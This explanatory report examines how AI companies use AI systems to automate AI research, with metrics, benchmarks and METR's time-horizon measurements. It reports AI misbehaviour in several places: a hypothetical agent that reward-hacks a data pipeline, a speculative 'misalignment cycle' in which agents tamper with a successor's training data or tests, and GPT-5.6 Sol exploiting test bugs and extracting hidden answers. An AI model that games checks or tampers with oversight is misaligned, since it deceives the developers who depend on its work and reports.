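# The automation of AI research by AI, and its risks

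## What does it mean for AI to help build AI?

AI R&D automation means shifting AI research and engineering work from people to AI systems. The companies that develop the most capable systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, use their own models to write software, run experiments and check results. Much of that work goes into making the next model. AI now writes most of the code inside such companies, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), a paper with authors at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several universities.

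When AI helps with AI research, the result can be a more capable AI, which may then take on more of the research. People study this kind of automation separately from the automation of other work, such as accounting, because of this feedback loop.

### How a frontier model gets made

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers in stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers turn it into a usable assistant or agent, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Developers then test the model, release it, and maintain the computers that serve it from day to day.

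The stages overlap a good deal, and jobs such as writing experiment code are part of all of them. For that reason, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, sorts the work by type of activity instead, dividing it into six phases and more than sixty tasks. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations. Its entry for computer research scientists lists duties such as analyzing problems to develop hardware and software solutions, which are too broad to show which tasks AI has taken over.

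To illustrate the six phases in order, suppose a company wants its next model to read long spreadsheets more accurately. In the "decide" phase, research leads decide whether to give the project computing power that another team also wants. In "design", a researcher plans an experiment that trains the model on spreadsheets with planted errors and compares it with a copy that didn't get that training. In "build", engineers write the training code and assemble the spreadsheets with their answers.

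The next stage is "run". Someone has to watch the training for problems and fix them, and someone has to keep the hardware working. In "analyze", the researcher finds that the model's test score rose but its performance on customers' real spreadsheets did not, and tries to find out why. In "communicate", the researcher writes a memo on the result, and the project goes back to the research leads for another decision.

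Epoch AI concedes that a list drawn from human work may not fit AI systems, which may not need to write memos to one another and might make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research. The list still helps show which tasks remain with people. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work more simply into scientists' tasks, such as forming hypotheses and choosing among ideas, and engineers' tasks, such as writing code and fixing bugs. When the workshop met in mid-2025, AI seemed to help most with engineering. Much of the scientists' work is research judgment, the skill of choosing which problems to work on, which experiments to run and which results to trust.

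### From a request to merged code

Most of the automation so far relies on coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. With early chatbots, a person copied the code into a file and tried it, whereas an agent can open the files itself, run commands, read the output and try again.

In a hypothetical but ordinary failure, a data pipeline (the chain of programs that collects and cleans text for training) stops overnight with an error. In the morning an engineer asks an agent to find out why and fix it. The agent reads the error log and traces the failure to the cleaning step, which has rejected every file from one supplier. It opens a few of those files and sees that the supplier now writes dates in a different order. To check that this is the cause, it runs the cleaning step on one old file and one new file, and only the new one fails.

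The agent then edits the code so that it accepts both date formats. It writes a new test that would have caught the problem and runs the existing tests. One of them now fails, because another program relied on the old format, so the agent corrects that program too. It submits the change as a proposal, with an explanation. Automated tests run again, and a reviewer reads the proposal. Once the reviewer approves it, the change becomes merged code, which means it is part of the shared codebase from which the company's systems are built. The engineer restarts the pipeline.

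The reviewer may also be an AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how an automated version of the company's model, Claude, checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. The article also describes a real repair similar to the invented one. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computers, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible. It reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days.

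The agent could also have solved the date problem badly, by setting the pipeline to skip any file it couldn't read. The job would have finished without an error, but the next model would have trained without that supplier's documents. This would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure without doing what the task was meant to achieve. A reviewer who checked only that the pipeline ran again would miss it.

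### A scale for who does the work

Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI automates. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, labels the same ratings as automation levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Label | Division of labor |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text; the work itself stays the same |
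| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects course and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

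Moving from AL3 to AL4 shifts the small decisions from the engineer to the agent. In the pipeline case, an engineer at AL3 asks the agent to find the faulty step, reads the answer, chooses a repair, asks for the code, and then decides what to test. At AL4, the engineer asks for a working pipeline and judges the finished proposal. The engineer still sets the goal and can reject the proposal, but no longer chooses how to reach the goal, and so sees less of the reasoning behind the result. Anthropic put 26 percent of its AI research and engineering work at AL4 in August 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

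Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. They also don't account for how important a task is. Anthropic describes how its employees' assignments grow with experience, from fixing a broken export button, to investigating a slow network, to deciding at the most senior level what a team should build next quarter. An AI that leads on fixing the button and one that leads on planning the quarter would both count as AL4, though only the second has taken over part of the company's direction.

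### Tools, automated research and self-improvement

People often use the same phrase for three different situations. Toner and colleagues, for instance, count any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automated R&D, though they note that automation comes in degrees.

AI can be a tool that helps a researcher write code faster, while the researcher still designs the experiment. Some observers see all current use this way and compare it to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

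Research can also be mostly automated, with AI systems doing most of the work while people choose the directions and judge the results. This is the case at AL3 and AL4, and Anthropic thinks the industry is probably heading there. The speed of the human work then limits how fast a project can go. If AI cut nine-tenths of a project's working time to nothing and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, the project would finish ten times faster, and no further improvement in the AI could speed it up. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because human review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew.

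In recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a better successor, which is better at building the next one. The process is "full" when people are no longer needed. Some writers, including OpenAI, also use the term for a process in which people still take part. Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

Older technologies had feedback loops too. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips. According to Chan and colleagues, AI differs in how much of the work it does. Chip-design software leaves most of the job to engineers, whereas AI systems are replacing people on a growing share of research tasks, so each improvement speeds up more of the process. The loop can also be faster, because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, while a better chip must first be manufactured.

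Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. A fast takeoff takes months, and a slow one takes many years. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which each improvement takes less time than the last because AI does the research. Chan and colleagues instead define it by the size of the acceleration, with years of progress compressed into months or less.

Full self-improvement need not produce an explosion. If every model took a year to build its successor without human help, and every successor were better by the same amount, progress would be steady. If the first successor took twelve months, the second six, the third three and so on, there would be an explosion, and in theory any number of generations would fit into two years. In practice the halving would have to stop, since a single frontier training run can now take three months or more. Acceleration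 might also begin while people are still involved, since AI that does most of the research could already speed it up a great deal.

### From Good's argument to company plans

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", Good wrote, in a passage that Toner and colleagues quote. His certainty is the weak point, because it assumes that each round of improvement comes at least as easily as the last. In the 2000s and 2010s Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed the idea under the name of recursive self-improvement, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *RSI Is the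 New AGI*.

The companies are planning for something less capable than Good's machine, since an AI need not surpass people at everything to do AI research. Chan and colleagues expect that AI research may be automated before most other work, because it is digital and has many clear measures of success. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It declared the first goal met in *Research acceleration* (2026), which defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's priorities, and OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor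 by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). These forecasts come from firms that raise money on their prospects. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, saw both some marketing and a good deal of sincere belief in Anthropic's account of its progress.

### Speed, lost visibility and inherited faults

The first worry is that faster AI progress would give governments and the public less time to notice a dangerous ability and respond to it. Defenses may not speed up equally. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine and deliver it to each recipient. Faster progress could also widen the gap between the models the public can use and those in internal deployment, meaning they are used inside the company that made them, often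 before any release.

The second is lost visibility. Toner and colleagues report that researchers already struggle to understand everything today's systems produce. Automation brings more output and leaves less time to read it, and competition discourages any one company from slowing down to examine it. People who stop doing the work may also lose the expertise needed to spot mistakes in it.

The third worry is that faults could pass from one model to the next. Some would be plain errors, like the supplier's documents that went missing from the training data. Others would come from misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned agent that helps train its successor could tamper with the training data or with the tests meant to expose the misalignment. Pistillo and colleagues call the result a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation inherits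 the faults of the one that built it and is also more capable. This is the most speculative of the three worries, and models might instead improve their successors' alignment. Anthropic also allows that well-aligned models could find solutions to misalignment that people have missed. Speed and lost visibility both affect which happens, since a fault that nobody finds before the next training run can end up in the next model.

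## How much of the work inside AI companies is now done by AI?

The answer depends heavily on the measure. At Anthropic, between May and August 2026, AI wrote more than 80 percent of the merged code, and interactive AI agents ran for six hours for every hour that employees worked. Yet the company rated AI as leading only 26 percent of the research and engineering, and as doing none of it entirely without people. OpenAI and Google use different measures. Nearly all the figures come from the companies, which chose what to measure and what to publish.

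### Who writes the code

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic was merging. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released an early version of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic counts the lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure is probably a little low, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the rest includes code that other software generated automatically.

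The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (Anthropic elsewhere uses a baseline of 2021 to 2025, but output had already begun to climb in 2025, so 2024 makes the cleaner comparison.) The number had been flat for four years before it began to rise, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. It rose faster once Claude could work alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Code has become easy to produce everywhere. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

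The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to how much human work AI has replaced, because that share can become very high as total output grows, even if people do as much as before. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now, of which Claude wrote 80 percent. The other 160 lines exceed the engineer's whole daily output in 2024. This arithmetic is rough, since some of those 160 lines would in reality be generated automatically or written by Claude. One Anthropic employee also reported writing no code at all for about five months.

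Some of the growth comes from work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors (failures in requests between programs) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. No company would have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes added to Claude's share of the code without replacing human work.

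Estimates of the productivity gain are accordingly much lower than the gain in lines of code. One guess, in a post on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, was that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because people can now easily generate a lot of very low-value code. Anthropic's own staff gave a higher estimate when the company polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

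There are good reasons to doubt such polls. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report, and criticized the survey's sample size and the detail and framing of its questions (METR 2026). METR's previous research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Google has reported the share of its new code generated by AI for longer than the other companies have, mostly through its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. On an earnings call in October 2024, Pichai said that the share was more than a quarter, as McKenna (2024) reported in *Fortune*. It reached 50 percent by the fall of 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Pichai described that code as AI-generated and approved by engineers,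 in a statement quoted by Kanchwala (2026) in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, so the figure measures how much code AI drafted, and people still reviewed it. The figure also covers the whole company, including software for search, maps and email, and the share for the teams that build its Gemini models could be higher or lower. Google also says that agents and engineers together completed a complex code migration (moving software from one system to another) six times faster than a year earlier, but this is one example that the company chose.

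### Hours, dollars and tokens

OpenAI reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts to 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday. Agents can run in parallel, so a researcher could reach that total by running four of them for a little over six hours. As recently as May, the agents' combined hours were still fewer than the researchers'.

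An hour of agent time has no fixed equivalent in human time. In the crash repair described earlier, Claude did two to three days of work in about two hours. But an agent might also spend a whole afternoon on an approach that an experienced engineer would have dropped in ten minutes, or it might be idle. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a person to respond.

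Anthropic's ratio is higher than OpenAI's, but it covers the whole company, including sales and legal work, whereas OpenAI's covers only its research organization. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August, interactive agents' hours outnumbered employees' hours by six to one. It also found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many of these employees now spend time building tools to keep track of the agents, which is work that did not exist before.

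OpenAI also reports agent use in dollars. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 a day of inference (the computing work of running a trained model), up from only modest use at the start of the year. The top tenth each used more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI calculates these amounts at the prices its customers pay, so its own costs may be quite different. It counts anyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

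The volume of AI-generated text has grown even faster. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (word fragments) in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase was thirteenfold for the median employee in a legal role. All the authors were OpenAI employees or paid contractors. Token counts are good evidence that people have changed how they work, but they are a poor measure of how much people get done, because an agent that fails three times before it succeeds produces more tokens than one that succeeds at once.

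OpenAI's count of experiments is closer to a measure of actual research. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. Agents probably explain some of the increase, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown a great deal, and more computing power allows more experiments whether people or agents set them up.

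### Which jobs researchers hand over

OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens by task, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January 2026, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output.

This fits the division of labor described in the previous section, in which engineering moves to AI sooner than research judgment. But token counts are a poor measure of planning. Deciding to cancel a project may take one sentence, while writing its code may take a hundred thousand tokens. If an agent's advice influenced what a team worked on next, the effect would barely show in OpenAI's chart.

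OpenAI's technical-support records are better evidence, because they track what people did and don't depend on anyone's ratings. Researchers used to post questions in an internal channel when an experiment would not run, and the number of posts per day has fallen. Several teams that held office hours for such problems noticed fewer visitors in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where researchers now take these questions. The most likely explanation is that they ask an agent instead. This is a narrow kind of work, but each problem used to interrupt both the researcher who had it and the colleague who knew the answer.

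### How often the agents succeed

Anthropic also tracks whether Claude completes the tasks its staff assign. The company divides Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude succeeded on 76 percent of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier.

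Another Claude model labels a session successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. This is fairly strict, since a session that ends well after one correction does not count. But a session may also need no corrections because the user missed a mistake. The agent in the earlier example, which set the data pipeline to skip unreadable files, could be counted as successful for this reason.

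A judge from the same family of models as the agent might also overlook the same things. Anthropic has some evidence on how much Claude catches, although it comes from code review, not from judging sessions. Anthropic tested its automated Claude-based reviewer on past changes to its code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer would have helped, but it would also have missed the other two-thirds.

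The mix of tasks can change too. As people learn what Claude is good at, they may bring it more of the problems it can solve, which would raise the success rate even if the model had not improved. They may also try harder problems, which would lower it. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the rates in the short term, though 50 points would be a large rise for such changes to explain.

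OpenAI's figures also show how often agents need help. An AI classifier sorts researchers' requests by how long they would take a person and checks whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. Agents must have completed an even smaller share of all tasks of that length without help, because this figure excludes failures. If they had succeeded at a hypothetical 70 percent, for example, they would have completed fewer than 35 percent without help.

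OpenAI's and Anthropic's success rates are not comparable, because OpenAI counts a task as a success even if a person had to intervene, while Anthropic leaves out sessions that needed corrections. OpenAI also excludes tasks whose outcome its classifier could not determine. In research, these may well include some of the hardest tasks, since it can take weeks to find out whether an idea was any good.

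Outside tests have given less favorable results. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) compared six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, on tasks from the organization's own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI is a small research group, and its tasks differ from fixing a training run at Anthropic. But it was judging the work as an employer, and it had no model to sell.

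### What OpenAI's "research intern" can do

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI "research intern". OpenAI's definition of the term covers only well-defined tasks done under human direction, some of them a few days long.

In the spreadsheet project from the previous section, a researcher might ask the system to train both models and compare their scores. Someone would already have chosen the question, the method and the measure. The system could then write the code, start both runs, fix whatever broke and report the result. People would still decide whether to use computing power on spreadsheets, and what to do if the scores rose but customers noticed no difference.

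OpenAI's definition doesn't specify a success rate or limit how often a person may step in. Agents needed help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed, and OpenAI says that more complex tasks need more steering, so tasks of a few days probably need more help still. A system could therefore meet the definition even if it completed only some long tasks and a researcher had to check on it regularly. A human intern also needs regular supervision, but normally needs less of it over the course of the internship.

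OpenAI also judged for itself, from its own measurements, that it had met the goal. But the figures it published with the claim, including the unflattering one on interventions, make the claim more believable.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic tried to measure directly who is in charge of the work, which counts of lines of code or hours don't show. Its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, rates how much of the company's AI research and engineering Claude does, on a scale from AL0 (not used) to AL5 (autonomous).

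Anthropic sampled its staff and grouped about 15,000 of their tasks into 542 nodes, or types of work. For example, "find out why last night's job stopped" might be a task in the node "debugging data pipelines". Two Claude models did the grading, one as a rater and the other as a judge. The index is the share of the work at each level. Anthropic also compared the models' ratings with those of its staff.

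Anthropic's index put 26 percent of the work at AL4 ("leads") for August 2026, none at AL5, and more than 90 percent at AL3 ("collaborates") or above, according to Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean-language account of the method. More than 64 percent of the work was therefore at AL3, where Claude does large parts of a job while a person directs it closely and makes the decisions.

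The share at AL4 rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent six months later. This may overstate the change in ability, because part of the jump may come from the way the scale divides the work. Suppose that in February Claude could do everything in a certain type of debugging except choose between two possible repairs. That work would be at AL3. If a new model could also make the choice, all of that work would move to AL4 at once, although Claude had already been doing most of it. Many types of work could have been just below AL4 in February. The share could also stop rising for a while if the remaining types need something that Claude is still bad at.

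The line between AL3 and AL4 also matters to Anthropic because the company worries about AI starting to make the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The index only partly captures this because its scale doesn't account for a task's importance.

The more basic problem is that Claude is rating Claude. The comparison with staff is a useful check, since a model that inflated its own role would tend to disagree with the people who work with it. But the staff could be wrong too. Someone who approves a finished change after a quick look may remember having directed the work, or may credit the agent with an idea that came up in a meeting. Park says an independent check would need a method shared by several companies and a test of the judge by an outside party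 or by another company's model.

### Why a large share need not mean fast progress

These figures are most useful for showing change over time. Code shares, agent hours and success rates all rose quickly in 2026 at companies that measure them in different ways, so one flawed method is unlikely to explain all the increases. Together with the empty office hours at OpenAI, the increases are strong evidence that the daily work of AI researchers has changed a great deal in a short time.

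These figures are much weaker evidence of speed, because the work left to people still limits the pace (Amdahl's law). OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its own metrics for this reason and because experiments need computing power that agents cannot supply. For example, a company could give AI 90 percent of its tasks and still have to wait three weeks for a training run to finish.

The figures also don't show where the extra effort goes. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may miss the wider consequences, such as whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. If agents wrote 80 percent of the code on both a safety team and a team training larger models, one team might still have gained far more from the help.

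The companies also have reasons to want particular answers. OpenAI sells the agents whose hours it counts, and its essay for businesses, *The work now within reach*, repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays to illustrate how more capable AI makes more work worth doing. Anthropic sells agents too, and it published its index days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown of AI development, a proposal that sounds more urgent if AI is already doing much of the research. These motives don't show that the numbers are wrong, and both companies published caveats that a purely promotional document would have left out. But the companies decide which tasks to count, which model does the judging and which results to release.

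Stories about individual successes deserve more suspicion than the averages. In a July 2026 note, METR warned that reports of AI's contributions to research lean toward successes, and that these contributions are hard to compare with human effort. Anthropic, for example, had more reason to mention the 800 fixes and the two-hour repair than to describe cases where an agent made no progress.

At the time of the workshop that Toner and colleagues reported on, nearly all the evidence came from patchy, voluntary company releases. METR has since carried out one outside assessment at Anthropic, and Anthropic says it will place evaluators from several organizations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. But in METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had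 found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

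## Which parts of AI research can AI do without people?

AI does best at the parts of research where someone has already set the goal and a computer can score the result. On some of these tasks, the latest models far outdo skilled people. AI is weaker at research judgment, and there is also less evidence about it. Records of everyday work inside companies mix execution and judgment, but controlled tests can separate them because every model gets the same task.

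### Making training code faster

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small language model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. The rewritten program must pass the same correctness checks as the original. The model changes the code, runs it, times it and tries again, as a researcher does when tuning an experiment. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. Clark's *Automating AI Research* lists later speedups of 16.5 times in November 2025, 30 times in February 2026, and 52 times in April with Claude Mythos Preview. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster.

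This does not mean that AI can make real training runs 52 times faster. As Anthropic points out, the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Suppose a program takes 52 minutes and spends 51 of them repeating a step it only needs to do once. An engineer who removes the repetition makes the program 52 times faster, but could not do the same for a program without that waste. Engineers at AI companies have already spent years removing waste from their training code. Anthropic's test program also runs on ordinary processors, while frontier models train on thousands of specialized chips, and much of the difficulty is keeping all the chips busy.

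The comparison with a person is more informative because the AI and the person start from the same code. But it covers at most one working day, and a person with a month would presumably get well past 4.

METR has seen similarly strong results on another task of this kind, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Mainly because of the speedrun result, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

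METR has also tested people working with AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Each was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot on a single task, and it measured the gain from using a later model, which is smaller than the gain from having AI at all.

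### How long a task can AI finish?

A time horizon combines results from many tasks into one number: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes half the time. To measure it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the point where that chance is 50 percent. The curve has this form:

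chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's time horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and b equal to 1, for example, the agent would succeed on 80 percent of 3-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks.

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with this horizon may still be unable to replace an employee for a day and a half. The human times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and an employee who knows the code might need much less time. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs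 lack.

In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half, and in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The horizon used to double every seven months, but has recently doubled about every four.

METR no longer has enough hard tasks to measure the best models well. Its main suite has 228 tasks, and only 31 of them take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). To estimate the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. Because it has so few, its estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, added that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. In May 2026, METR noted on its chart that measurements above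 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model exploiting bugs in the tests more often than any other public model it had tried in the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours if it left them out. The interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

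METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. METR and Epoch AI also built a benchmark of longer tasks, MirrorCode, in which an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR (2026) reports that agents can now complete some of these tasks that would take people weeks. But these long tasks are unusually well defined, because the agent can check its program against the behavior of the original.

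Two outside analyses tested which parts of METR's chart are reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, though the horizons themselves could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The best models went through that easy range at around the time of Opus 3, so the chart exaggerates their progress in that period. It shows the growth since then more accurately.

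Another criticism is that the chart leads people to expect too much of AI in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, at a success rate of 80 percent. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons, so the gap is stronger evidence against the forecasts than against METR's measure. Still, METR had found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and a gap this large suggests that people should not read a horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI.

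### Benchmarks of research work

OpenAI has built its own test of whether a model can help improve AI. The tasks include finding faults in research systems, speeding up the low-level code that runs on AI chips, improving training recipes and running machine-learning experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent on this self-improvement index, compared with 41.7 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, according to *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an introduction to recursive self-improvement on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. The score is useful for comparing the two models, but it doesn't measure how close either is to building its successor. OpenAI has not published the full tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them, so nobody outside the company can tell what the missing 42 percent consists of.

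Public benchmarks are easier to interpret. Clark collected these scores in the spring of 2026, and newer models have come out since.

| Benchmark | What the AI has to do | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix a reported problem in real software | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| CORE-Bench | Run a published paper's code and reproduce its results | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
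| MLE-Bench | Build machine-learning systems for 75 past competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Train a small model to do better on a chosen test | | 25–28% (April 2026); human-trained versions score 51% |

The scores are lower where the AI has more to decide. In CORE-Bench, the agent is given the code and data and has to get them working and find the right numbers in the output. In PostTrainBench, the agent must choose the training data and the method. It also faces a demanding comparison with versions of the same small models that professional researchers prepared for release. Agents also seem better at improving a method than at replacing it. In AI4AI-Bench, a newer benchmark, most agents left the core learning algorithm alone when they tried to improve a training process, according to Huxiu.

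### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to test judgment directly. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments where the researcher chose a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. It then gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the proposed step or the researcher's was better.

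Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons. In April 2026, Mythos Preview won 64 percent, or about 17 more of the 129 moments.

These figures don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision had turned out badly, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. A second researcher, or the same one after a night's sleep, might also have won more than half the time. The comparison also favored the model because the judge could see that the researcher's idea had led to a detour, while nobody had tried the model's idea and exposed its flaws.

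Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20 percent of the time. Because these moments were chosen because the researcher did well, this result understates the models' ability, while the other result overstates it.

If every decision resembled either the detours or the strong moves, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent of the former and 20 percent of the latter, about 68 percent of decisions would have to be detours for it to match the researchers by winning half overall. Skilled researchers are probably not on the wrong track that often. This estimate is rough, because most real decisions must lie between the two kinds, and Anthropic's test leaves those out. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence, because both models faced the same moments. It suggests that Claude is getting better at noticing when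 an investigation is going wrong.

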